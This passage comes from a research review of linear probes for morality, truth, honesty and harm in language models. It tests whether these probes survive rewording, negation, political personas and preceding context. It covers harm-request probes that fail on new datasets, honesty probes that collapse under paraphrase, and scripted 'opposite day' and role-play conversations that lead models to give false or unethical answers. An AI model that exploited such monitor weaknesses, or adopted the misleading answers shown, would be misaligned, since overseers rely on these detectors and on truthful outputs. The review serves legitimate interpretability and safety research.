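An easy check would be to run the sentiment probe on the 200 moral pairs without retraining it, since Reblitz-Richardson had both. If it also scored about 0.85, there would be no reason to call the other probe moral. In his later paper on moral foundations, he names emotional charge as the main alternative explanation he has not ruled out for what the foundation directions have in common. He proposes a control set of pleasant and unpleasant sentences without moral content, each matched with a neutral one.

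Other researchers have built items that vary morality and pleasantness separately. *Value Entanglement* (2026) studies how much the moral value of a text affects a model's treatment of grammatical and economic value. To test whether pleasantness caused this effect, the researchers added sets of morally neutral texts that vary in pleasantness. Across 30 combinations of model and item set, the correlation averaged 0.28 for pleasantness and 0.48 for morality, and it was smaller for pleasantness in 27 of them. So pleasantness alone has some of the effect, but less than moral content does. The researchers also wrote items that attach pleasant clauses to immoral acts and unpleasant clauses to moral ones. Testing a moral probe on these items could show whether it follows morality or pleasantness.

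Another possibility, between morality and tone, is that models have a general representation of better and worse that includes moral matters. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this in 14 models with 227 pairs of short phrases that five annotators had checked. In 80 pairs, the two phrases differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In 107, they differ by some other norm, such as manners, prudence, craftsmanship or the quality of evidence. The remaining 40 do not concern anyone's conduct.

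Liga and colleagues found a single direction in each model that moved all three kinds of judgment alike when added to the activation at the last token. They also looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The heads that most affected a model's moral answers accounted for the same share of the total effect for other norms (a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it). Without that word, the share was also the same for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person.

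The models do distinguish morality from other norms. When asked what kind of matter a phrase was, they ranked the annotators' answer first among the five options for 81–92% of prompts. But removing the direction for the moral category, or replacing it with the direction for another norm, weakened the preference for the morally better version by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested. Most of what affects these models' moral verdicts would also affect their verdicts on other norms, such as table manners.

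None of the 14 models is an OLMo, and Liga and colleagues did not test whether a trained probe transfers. But their results make it likely that a good-versus-bad probe that still works when the construction changes measures something broader than morality. They have released their pairs, so anyone with a moral probe can check this by running it on the pairs about manners and prudence.

### From plain statements to dilemmas

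The four constructions are all single sentences of 8 to 19 words, so the style hardly changes between training and test. Reblitz-Richardson tested a bigger change by running his six foundation probes, trained to separate plain moral statements from neutral ones, on short narrative dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each dilemma is paired with a neutral sentence.

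With the cutoffs from training, the care and fairness probes transferred well, but the authority and loyalty probes nearly failed. Reblitz-Richardson measures transfer with Youden's J, the share of moral texts a probe flags minus the share of neutral texts it flags. J was below 0.2 for authority and loyalty, which means an accuracy below 60% on a balanced test. A larger OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters did no better.

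He then dropped the cutoff and checked only whether each dilemma scored higher than its neutral partner. All six probes got more than 95% of pairs right. Directions computed as a difference of averages did nearly as well, with authority the weakest at about 91%. The change of style had shifted the scores but mostly kept their order. The authority probe therefore needed only a new cutoff, although its accuracy with the old one suggested that it worked only on plain statements.

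However, ranking a dilemma above a neutral sentence is fairly easy. The dilemmas are full of conflict and suffering, unlike the neutral sentences, so emotional charge could again explain the result. The result also doesn't show that the authority direction detects authority in particular. The six foundation directions overlap, and the care direction might rank dilemmas about authority and loyalty just as well. Testing each direction on dilemmas that don't involve its foundation would show how much of the 95% is specific to that foundation.

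### Newly written questions

In a harder test, Shi tried the style probe, which separates rule questions from consequence questions, on 32 handwritten items with phrasings that do not appear in the training data.

| Method | Familiar wording | New wording | Right answers out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 |
| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 |
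| Counts of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 |
| Hand-picked keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 |

The probe beats the stronger of the two word-count classifiers, which counts single words, by 0.094, or three items. Shi gives this gap as 0.156, which is the gap to the weaker classifier, and concludes from it that the probe picks up something beyond the word statistics of the training templates.

Nineteen out of 32 is also what guessing often produces. The chance that a fair coin gives 19 or more heads in 32 tosses is

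P(X ≥ 19) = Σ C(32, k) / 2³², summed from k = 19 to 32, ≈ 0.19

A 95% confidence interval for the probe's true accuracy runs from about 42% to 74%, so the result is compatible both with chance performance and with a probe that still works reasonably well. Shi would have needed about 220 items for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 59.4% from 50%. By contrast, the keyword matcher got 24 answers right, and random guessing would get at least that many only about once in 300 attempts.

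The drop from 1.000 is still real, because a nearly perfect probe would not miss 13 items. One of the printed pairs suggests a cause. A doctor has one dose of a drug, a 70-year-old was first on the waiting list, and a 10-year-old also needs it. Both questions open with "Given that", but the rule question continues with a first-come-first-served rule and the consequence question with the life-years the child would gain. In most of the training data, "Given" introduces a rule. Shi reports that shared openings like this account for many of the probe's errors, and the same reliance on opening words probably explains its failure on the deontology part of ETHICS. A list of keywords can do better than the probe because words such as "rule" still reveal the answer.

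Half the items are about law rather than morality, so the test changes the subject as well as the wording. Scoring the moral and legal halves separately would help a little, but with 16 items each, the scores would be very noisy.

Shi also tested the direction for reasoning style on neutral prompts, which leave the model free to reason from rules or from consequences. If the direction captures reasoning style, it should predict which the model does. The correlation was −0.056 (p = 0.79). These figures imply only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate correlation, but it gives no evidence that the direction measures more than the question's phrasing.

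The probe for the verdict itself, which is closer to a moral probe in the usual sense, got every familiar item right. Shi gives no score for it on the 32 new items, although 20 of them form ten pairs that would test it well. Each pair asks two questions about the same scenario, with opposite correct answers. For example, giving the drug to the 70-year-old is acceptable under the waiting-list rule but not when judged by life-years. A probe that registers only how pleasant or unpleasant the scenario is would give both questions the same answer, so it must get exactly one right. The language model itself answered 12 of the 20 correctly, so the pairs are hard but perhaps not impossible.

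### Paraphrasing the same scenario

A probe can fail on new items because they are harder. Testing it on paraphrases of the original items rules out that explanation. If "I broke into a building" becomes "I forced my way into a building", the act is just as wrong, so a probe that detects wrongness should give both sentences about the same score.

After submitting their paper, Xu and colleagues generated rewordings of ETHICS test scenarios and compared their probe's predictions on the two versions. The correlation was low, and they concede in the paper's limitations that their probes depend partly on wording. They don't report the correlation itself, how many scenarios they reworded, or which of their five probes and six models they tested.

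The missing number matters because a correlation can be fairly low for a probe that works equally well on both versions. Suppose that the labels are balanced, that the probe is right on a share a of the originals and a share b of the paraphrases, and that its errors on the two versions are unrelated. The correlation between its yes-or-no predictions is then

r = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

In Llama-3.3-70B the utilitarian probe reached 84%. If it kept that accuracy on paraphrases, the correlation would be 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.46. If its accuracy fell to 60%, the correlation would be 0.14. People might call either of these low, but the first probe has transferred and the second mostly hasn't. For a probe with 95% accuracy on both versions the figure would be 0.81. (Errors on the same difficult scenarios would push all these numbers up.)

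Rewording could also lower the correlation by shifting scores past the cutoff, as happened with Reblitz-Richardson's dilemmas. Comparing accuracy with AUROC on the paraphrases would distinguish these cases.

Rewording an account may also change the model's own verdict, and the output of a probe that tracks the verdict should then change too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) applied 11 kinds of edit to 2,939 accounts of everyday conflicts and gave them to four models. The verdict changed in 12.4% of cases. It was by far the least stable when the model had first blamed nobody, changing in 54.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% when the model had first blamed the other person. In one account, the edit replaced the narrator's closing question about being at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched to blaming the narrator.

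Changes on this scale can't explain a low correlation. If a probe matched the model's verdicts perfectly, and 12.4% of verdicts flipped between two equally common options, the correlation would still be 1 − 2 × 0.124, or about 0.75. ETHICS should produce fewer flips than that, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out items people disagreed on and because some of the 11 edits do more than reword. If Xu and colleagues found a correlation well below 0.75, most of the instability probably came from the probe. They could confirm this by giving the model the paraphrases and counting how many of its answers change.

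Xu and colleagues maintain that their uneven transfer matrix is still accurate as a description. It is, but the paraphrase test makes it more likely that the unevenness came from shared surface cues rather than separate ethical subspaces.

Nobody seems to have published a proper measurement of how well moral probes work on paraphrased text. Reblitz-Richardson describes such a test in an appendix but leaves it for future work. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the AUROC of an honesty direction fell from nearly perfect to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the wording changed, so a probe that does well on the original wording may do poorly on another.

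The closest test for morality, by Liga and colleagues, changed less of the wording. They showed each phrase in two prompts, one ending "is morally" and the other ending "is". They also looked at features, recurring patterns that a separate network extracts from the activations. The features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" and much less to what the phrase was about. They had 14 sets of features, from seven of the models. With "morally" in the prompt, 12 of the sets had more features separating moral pairs from other norms than separating one norm from another. Without it, only 3 did.

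A probe trained to tell moral text from other text may learn to detect a moral word in the question if only the moral examples contain one. A probe for good versus bad is safer because the word appears in both classes. Its cutoff may still fail to separate them when the word disappears, as happens in ETHICS when the question changes from "Is this morally acceptable?" to "Is this scenario just?"

### Steering as a check on what the probe found

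When Xu and colleagues steered the model with their probe directions, its preference between options A and B shifted but its ethical accuracy did not improve. They take this as a sign that the probes capture the structure of the task rather than its ethical content.

The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering adds the same vector to every scenario. A true direction for "acceptable" would push all answers towards "acceptable", correcting some mistakes on acceptable acts and creating new ones on unacceptable acts. On a balanced test of an unbiased model, these changes would roughly cancel, so even a perfect moral direction would leave accuracy about the same.

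In Shi's experiments, steering with the style direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.613 to 0.650, or nine more correct answers out of 240. The largest gain, from 0.183 to 0.317, came on consequence questions where the right answer was "acceptable". Qwen rarely gave that answer without steering, so a push towards it was bound to raise accuracy on those questions. Because the gain came from offsetting this bias, it is weak evidence that the direction has anything to do with ethics.

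A general push towards "acceptable" can also explain the results on the ten conflict pairs. Steering corrected three of the ten rule questions and changed none of the answers to the consequence questions. Shi argues that a general push would have changed both kinds. But Shi also suggests that the model was already very confident about the consequence questions, and a general push changes only answers close to the boundary.

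The change in letter preference is more informative, provided that the letters were independent of the verdicts. Xu and colleagues mention random order only for the utilitarian options. If A always stood for "acceptable" in the commonsense prompts, a push towards A would look identical to a push towards "acceptable". Swapping the letters on half of the items would distinguish the two, because a direction for the verdict should push towards A on one half and B on the other, while a direction for the letter would push towards the same letter on both.

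Shi avoided the problem by measuring the model's preference for words like "acceptable" and "yes" over their opposites. For acts whose correct answer was "acceptable", adding the verdict direction raised this preference by 1.11 in natural-log odds (roughly tripling the odds) when the question cited a rule, but lowered it by 0.41 when the question was about consequences. The second shift is small, and random directions moved the preference by 0.64 and 0.78 on average at a lower strength. Still, a direction for moral acceptability should have raised the preference in both cases.

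## The same tests on probes for truth, honesty and harm

Researchers have tested the effects of rewording more thoroughly on probes for truth, honesty and harmful requests than on moral probes. Truth is the easiest of these to study, because "Paris is the capital of France" stays true when somebody misspells or translates it.

### Rewording statements and questions

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in several ways and measured how well three methods could still tell them apart. Two were probes on activations, one linear and one a small neural network. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

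In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two probes and P(True) all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements. Typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order (as in "Much to learn, you still have") lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to how improbable the altered text was under the model. Translation into French or Spanish had a larger effect, although the model assigned the translations only slightly lower probability than the originals. Negation did not change the probes' AUROC but noticeably lowered that of P(True).

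Haller and colleagues plot the drop for each change without giving figures. They do give a slope for each model, which measures how fast AUROC falls as the text becomes less probable. Four of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
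| Llama-3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

These slopes allow only rough comparisons. The paper calls them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so their units are unclear. A flat slope can also mean that a probe never worked on the original statements.

The researchers trained a new probe on each altered version, so the drops aren't failures of transfer. Even a probe fitted to misspelled statements separated true from false less well. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is itself brittle, but the results for the 70-billion-parameter model count against this. Its probes had the steepest slopes in the table, while its P(True) slope was fairly shallow. P(True) also declined less than the probes did on the other three datasets. This suggests that the model could still classify many altered statements as true or false when asked,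 and that the probes had become worse at detecting the information.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested transfer across negation. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without negation but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well, but someone who looked only at layer 7 would have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth.

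Haller and colleagues also report results for two moral subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For Llama-3.1-8B, the neural-network probe distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 on "moral disputes" and 0.72 on "moral scenarios", with slopes of −0.44 and −1.29 respectively. The difference in slope may have little to do with morality, because scenario items are more than twice as long and subjects with very long items tended to degrade faster. These probes also predict whether an exam answer is correct, which is different from whether an act is good.

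*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* tested an honesty probe on an unusual task. For each of five models, the probe had to tell the activations of a copy fine-tuned on correct answers from those of a copy fine-tuned on plausible wrong answers. It scored at least 0.9997 on the original wording but fell to near chance on reworded text. The rewording test used 106 questions at each of three levels: replacing words, restructuring sentences, and translating into another language and back.

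The paper doesn't give the probe's score on the same 106 questions in their original wording, which would be the fair comparison. The closest check it reports kept each question entirely in either the training set or the test set. This lowered AUROC by at most 0.02, so unfamiliar questions alone don't explain the collapse. The probe also reached 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU questions about subjects such as physics and philosophy.

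It would be surprising if rewording hurt a probe more than a change of subject. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.587 after word replacement, 0.593 after restructuring and 0.579 after back-translation. Another explanation is that the model copies in this test may have been fine-tuned with different settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was no longer available. If the probe was trained on one pair of copies and tested on another, it could have failed on the original wording too. A control experiment makes this more plausible, because probes could almost perfectly distinguish two copies fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty. The result is therefore weak evidence that rewording breaks honesty probes. It is even weaker evidence about moral probes, which are normally trained and tested on a single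 unchanged model.

### What harm probes learned from their training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen requests from the training datasets. On new datasets it fell by 4 to 21 points for harmless requests and by 56 to 99 points for harmful ones. (The paper's text gives the overall range as 15 to 99, which leaves out the smaller drops in its own table.)

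Each test set contained only one class, so a probe that calls everything harmless gets 0% on the harmful set and 100% on the harmless one. The near-0% scores of some probes on harmful requests therefore don't show that they are worse than guessing. Youden's J, which Reblitz-Richardson used on his dilemmas, takes both sets into account. With HarmBench as the harmful set and Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the harmless one, J ranges from −0.10 to 0.15 across the 14 probes. This is equivalent to 45% to 58% accuracy on a balanced test, which is roughly chance.

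A shifted cutoff can't fully explain this, because nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones. No cutoff could have produced that result if every harmful request still scored higher than every harmless one.

Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short sequences of words scored 84–100% on the original datasets, so the vocabulary was enough to distinguish most requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content but keep the grammar, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still called 63–92% of these requests harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests to remove the typical instruction pattern, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. The content was harmless both times, so the form of the request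 must have caused most of the errors.

Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

These experiments show which cues the probes used, but they don't show that the models fail to represent harm. Form and harm went together in the training data, so nothing in training required a probe to separate them. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly, the models classified 96.5–100% of requests correctly. Changing the classifier didn't solve the problem, and neither did reading the first or middle layer instead of the last. Training a probe on the original and cleaned requests together would test whether it can find harm when form no longer predicts it.

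### Where truth probes did transfer

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that probes transferred better when trained on more varied data. In Llama-2-7B-chat, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 82% on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. A probe trained on 41 datasets averaged 69% on the same eight, although its training data contained none of their task types. Adding training examples from the eight raised the average to 79%. Compared with that 79%, the more varied data reduced the shortfall from 25 points to 10.

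Ten examples from each training dataset worked about as well as 800, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity. But GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers, and some of the transfer may come from a style those answers share.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) used a single training dataset and changed the labels instead. They added "True" or "False" after a model's answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. They put "True" after half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, so the probe could not predict the label from an answer's length or style alone.

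In Gemma-2-2B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on its training dataset, 0.74 on a second and 0.65 on a third. An ordinary correct-or-incorrect probe scored slightly higher on the training dataset, at 0.77, but fell to 0.65 and 0.54 on the other two. Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of six such transfer tests across three small models. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens.

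Bhandari and colleagues also found that small neural networks usually transferred better than linear probes. But their labels favour neural networks, because whether "True" is right depends on the combination of the added word and whether the answer is correct. A neural network can compute that combination itself, while a linear probe works only if the model has already computed it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the successful transfer closest to morality. The team trained linear probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The ethical items were 4,000 short scenarios from the commonsense part of ETHICS, each followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

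Xu and colleagues used the same model and the same part of ETHICS as Ying and colleagues, yet their commonsense probe got only 51% on justice. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Ying and colleagues' format suggests that their label records whether the reply is correct, which means the same for a moral verdict as for "Peter Pan can fly". In Xu and colleagues' test, the label meant different things in the commonsense and justice parts. If this reading is right, Ying and colleagues found a truth direction that extends to uncontroversial moral verdicts, not a direction for good acts.

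Their probes did fail on one kind of lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a single linear probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying did well on each of them, so the failed transfers did not mean that a shared direction was missing.

They also found a better way to compare directions than ordinary cosine similarity. For probe directions a and b, it is

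cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, so axes along which the texts hardly vary count for little. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The directions for definitions and facts had an ordinary cosine near zero, although the definition probe reached 0.99 on facts.

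That weakens one argument in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which cites low cosines as evidence that different tasks have separate truth directions. The cosines add little evidence for this, but the paper also reports failed transfers, which still need an explanation.

Model size doesn't seem to explain which probes transfer. Wang and colleagues' harm probes failed in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' probes, which used differences of averages, scored 77% on new tasks in Mistral-7B and 74% in the larger Llama-2-13B.

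### Applying this to moral valence

Moral probes could use the same kind of balanced labels. A researcher could follow each act with "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", using each reply equally often for good and bad acts, and train the probe to predict whether the reply is correct. The pleasantness of the act would then not predict the label, which would remove the main doubt about Reblitz-Richardson's sentence pairs. The researcher could score the act itself by subtracting the probe's score with "This is wrong" from its score with "This is not wrong".

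Like the harm probes, a moral probe can learn the form of the sentences if bad acts are written in a different form from good ones. Layer choice also matters, as in the negation tests, because a moral probe on an early layer might classify "I did not break into a building" as a bad act.

Training on many corpora is harder for morality than for truth, because the corpora have to agree on what the label means. Suppose two corpora would give opposite labels to 20% of acts. A probe that assigns each act one label can match both corpora on at most 80% of acts and only one corpus on the rest, so its average accuracy can't exceed 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. Truth datasets contain labelling errors too, but people can usually check the labels against the facts.

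When researchers reword examples to test a moral probe, human judges would also need to confirm that the moral label still holds before a changed score could count as the probe's mistake. Misspelling a statement about Paris doesn't change whether it is true, but a small change in how someone describes a conflict can alter who seems to be at fault.

The successful transfer to ethical statements may not extend to disputed cases, which ETHICS leaves out. When people disagree about an act, "This is wrong" has no agreed label, and a probe trained to recognise correct verdicts might instead reflect the majority opinion in the model's training data. Testing the probe on acts that groups judge differently, with each group's verdicts recorded separately, would show which group's verdicts it matches.

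## Tests that add context before the moral question

In ordinary use, a moral question usually follows other text, such as a conversation, a document or a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). That text changes the activations that a probe reads. Researchers can measure the effect by changing only the text before the question.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran such a test on an ethics direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes/no questions about ethics, such as "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary?" (an invented example). They showed the model each question twice with no other text in the context, once with the assistant answering "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. They then fitted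 a logistic regression on these activations to separate the ethically correct answers from the incorrect ones.

Reading the activation at the answer lets researchers score both answers, including the one the model would never give. But as with Ying and colleagues' truth probes, the score applies to the answer rather than the act, so "Yes, it is wrong" should score high.

Lampinen and colleagues summarise the scores on held-out questions as a margin:

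margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over all questions q

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the right answer and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer about the diary scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a new context changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3.

As in pairwise ranking, a shift in all the scores cancels out. So does a general drift towards "Yes", as long as "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. But the margin doesn't show how many questions reversed, since a few large reversals can outweigh many small differences in the right direction.

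The researchers then put a short conversation before the question. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant plays along by denying that it is opposite day. In two more exchanges, it claims that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

Over this exchange the ethics margin went from positive to negative, so by the end the direction ranked the wrong answers above the right ones. The same happened in Qwen3 14B, with more noise. Without the exchange, Qwen had answered only 73–78% of the ethics questions correctly, while Gemma had answered more than 97% correctly. The paper plots the ethics margins but doesn't give their values, so the change of sign is clearer than the size of the change.

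The ethics direction reversed even though both example answers in the prompt concern facts, not ethics. This suggests that the model applied the game's rule to a new subject. Its answers to general science questions also followed the rule, and its accuracy on them fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

### Results for factuality only

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their directions tracked whichever answer the model treats as appropriate, which is normally also the factual or ethical one. They therefore fitted a new factuality direction on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, labelling the true answers as correct in both. They do not report doing the same for ethics, and their remaining experiments all concern factuality.

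The new factuality direction still reversed in long role-played conversations. In one, the assistant discusses whether it is conscious, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the direction scored wrong answers above right ones on questions about the conversation's topic, while general science questions mostly kept their order. The model's own answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general science.

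The science questions were stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. One of their several tests was how well the direction sorted general questions after these same conversations. But the direction also sorted the topic questions less well than the general ones at the other layers where it worked.

Replaying a scripted conversation had much the same effect as having the model write it. In a scripted argument between two models about consciousness, the direction switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the scores very little, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may just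 be worse at following a long conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which finds a direction without labels by looking for one that gives a question's two answers opposite scores. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on general questions, so leaving out the labels didn't prevent failures when the context changed.

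### Three explanations for the ethics reversal

One explanation is that the direction tracks the answer the assistant is expected to give in its current role. On opposite day, the assistant is supposed to say that reading a friend's diary isn't wrong, so that answer gets the high score. This would also explain why the factuality direction followed the sides in the scripted argument.

Another possibility is that the model came to represent reading the diary as acceptable within the game. Two jokes about Antarctica and the sun seem unlikely to cause this change, although a long conversation defending an immoral act might.

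The direction may also never have been specific to ethics. It was trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, and Ying and colleagues had found that truth probes trained on factual statements work on moral verdicts. Liga and colleagues found attention heads that serve both moral and other norms. Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. A lack of specificity could explain why the ethics and factuality directions behaved alike, but not why either reversed, so it has to be combined with one of the other two explanations.

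Lampinen and colleagues could test whether each direction is specific to its topic by scoring the factual questions with the ethics direction and the ethical questions with the factuality direction. If each direction also sorts the other set of questions, and both reverse together, there is little reason to call one of them ethical.

They could also refit the ethics direction with opposite-day examples, then test it in a different role, such as a con artist defending his tricks. If the new direction still ranked the ordinary moral answers higher, the model would still be representing those verdicts while playing the role, and the original direction had probably tracked the expected answer. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the new direction might only detect opposite day.

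A third test would read the activation earlier, at the end of a description of the act and before any question or answer. Where the activation is read can matter a lot. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between a direction for harmful requests, read at the user's instruction, and a direction for refusal, read where the model decides how to respond. The paper also builds a moral-judgment direction by comparing activations before approving and disapproving verdicts on items with the same correct label. That direction should track the verdict the model is about to give rather than the correct one. If it reversed on opposite day while a direction read at the end of the description stayed the same, the expected-answer explanation would look right.

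The model's later reasoning could provide evidence too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing historical characters changes how a model represents truth in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* With a system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B took on the characters' identities in every test. But false claims that a character would have believed stayed close to other false claims along the truth direction. When challenged, versions of the model fine-tuned to play the characters maintained such claims only 14.2% of the time.

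These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. One possible reason is that the system prompts used by Sturgeon and colleagues only describe a character, while the scripts used by Lampinen and colleagues show the assistant already making the false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also read the activation at the end of a statement in the user's message rather than at the assistant's answer, but this is a less likely reason because placing the statement in the assistant's turn made little difference.

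A moral version of the challenge test could start with a conversation where the assistant defends stealing from a friend. The researcher would then ask what the friend is owed, or how to advise someone planning the same theft. If the model went back to treating the theft as a wrong that needs repair, its earlier defence probably reflected only the role it was playing.

### Political personas

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested moral probes after changing the model's role. They trained the probes without a system prompt on matched pairs of ordinary acts, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick and falsely claiming to be sick to avoid a shift. At test time, they added a system prompt that told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican.

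On 400 unseen ordinary acts, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B were about 99% accurate without a persona and stayed highly accurate with either a liberal or a conservative one. But on contested acts, which covered 30 topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, their scores changed sharply with the persona. For acts that conservatives were expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

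The direction was the same each time, so the persona must have changed the activations. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that it changes how concepts relate to one another. They placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, computed separately for each persona. Without a system prompt, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" did (0.79).

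This is evidence that personas change more than the final choice of answer. But the researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where a probe can also pick up the upcoming answer. The changes appeared about 40–50% of the way through the layers, so testing the probe at the end of the act, before any later prompt tokens, would help to separate the personas' other effects from the upcoming answer.

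The high accuracy on ordinary acts doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. American liberals and conservatives mostly agree that lying to a supervisor to avoid work is wrong, so a probe that tracked the persona's verdict would also score about 99%. A persona that rejects ordinary morality, such as a proud swindler, would be a better test. If the expected-answer explanation is right, the probe should start to classify his lies as acceptable.

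Contested acts have no agreed label that would show the changed scores to be mistakes. If the model playing a conservative says that buying a gun is acceptable, a probe that gives "acceptable" a 97% probability has predicted the verdict correctly. The score would mislead only someone who took it as a fixed property of the model. Researchers also need to record each model's own answers, because personas can affect models differently. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), assigned personas made GPT-4o blame the narrator of a dilemma more, but made Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B blame the narrator less.

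### Context that should change the verdict

A moral probe should ignore some additions and respond to others. Suppose a probe calls an act acceptable when its score is above zero. The scores below are invented:

| Text given to the model | Correct label | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I took my neighbour's car without asking. | Unacceptable | −2 |
| The street smelled of rotting fish that morning. Later, I took my neighbour's car without asking. | Unacceptable | +1 |
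| My neighbour had collapsed and no ambulance could come. I took his car without asking and drove him to hospital. | Acceptable | +1 |

Both additions raise the score by 3. The smell has nothing to do with whether taking the car was wrong, so the change in the second row is an error. The emergency gives a good reason for taking it, so a probe that stayed at −2 in the third row would be wrong. A test that measured only how far the scores moved would penalize both changes equally, so people have to check the labels again, as with reworded items.

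Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that irrelevant text can change the models' own answers. They preceded moral scenarios with short first-person stories rewritten to address the model as "you". Some stories described something pleasant, such as a picnic, and others something unpleasant, such as a foul smell. In clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 29.7 percentage points.

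Much of this effect came from adding a story, not from its unpleasantness. In these scenarios, no model's probability of acting morally was more than about 9 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones, so neutral stories alone must have lowered Llama's probability by about 20 points. Tone mattered more when Gemma-3-4B judged everyday situations. Unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with neutral ones.

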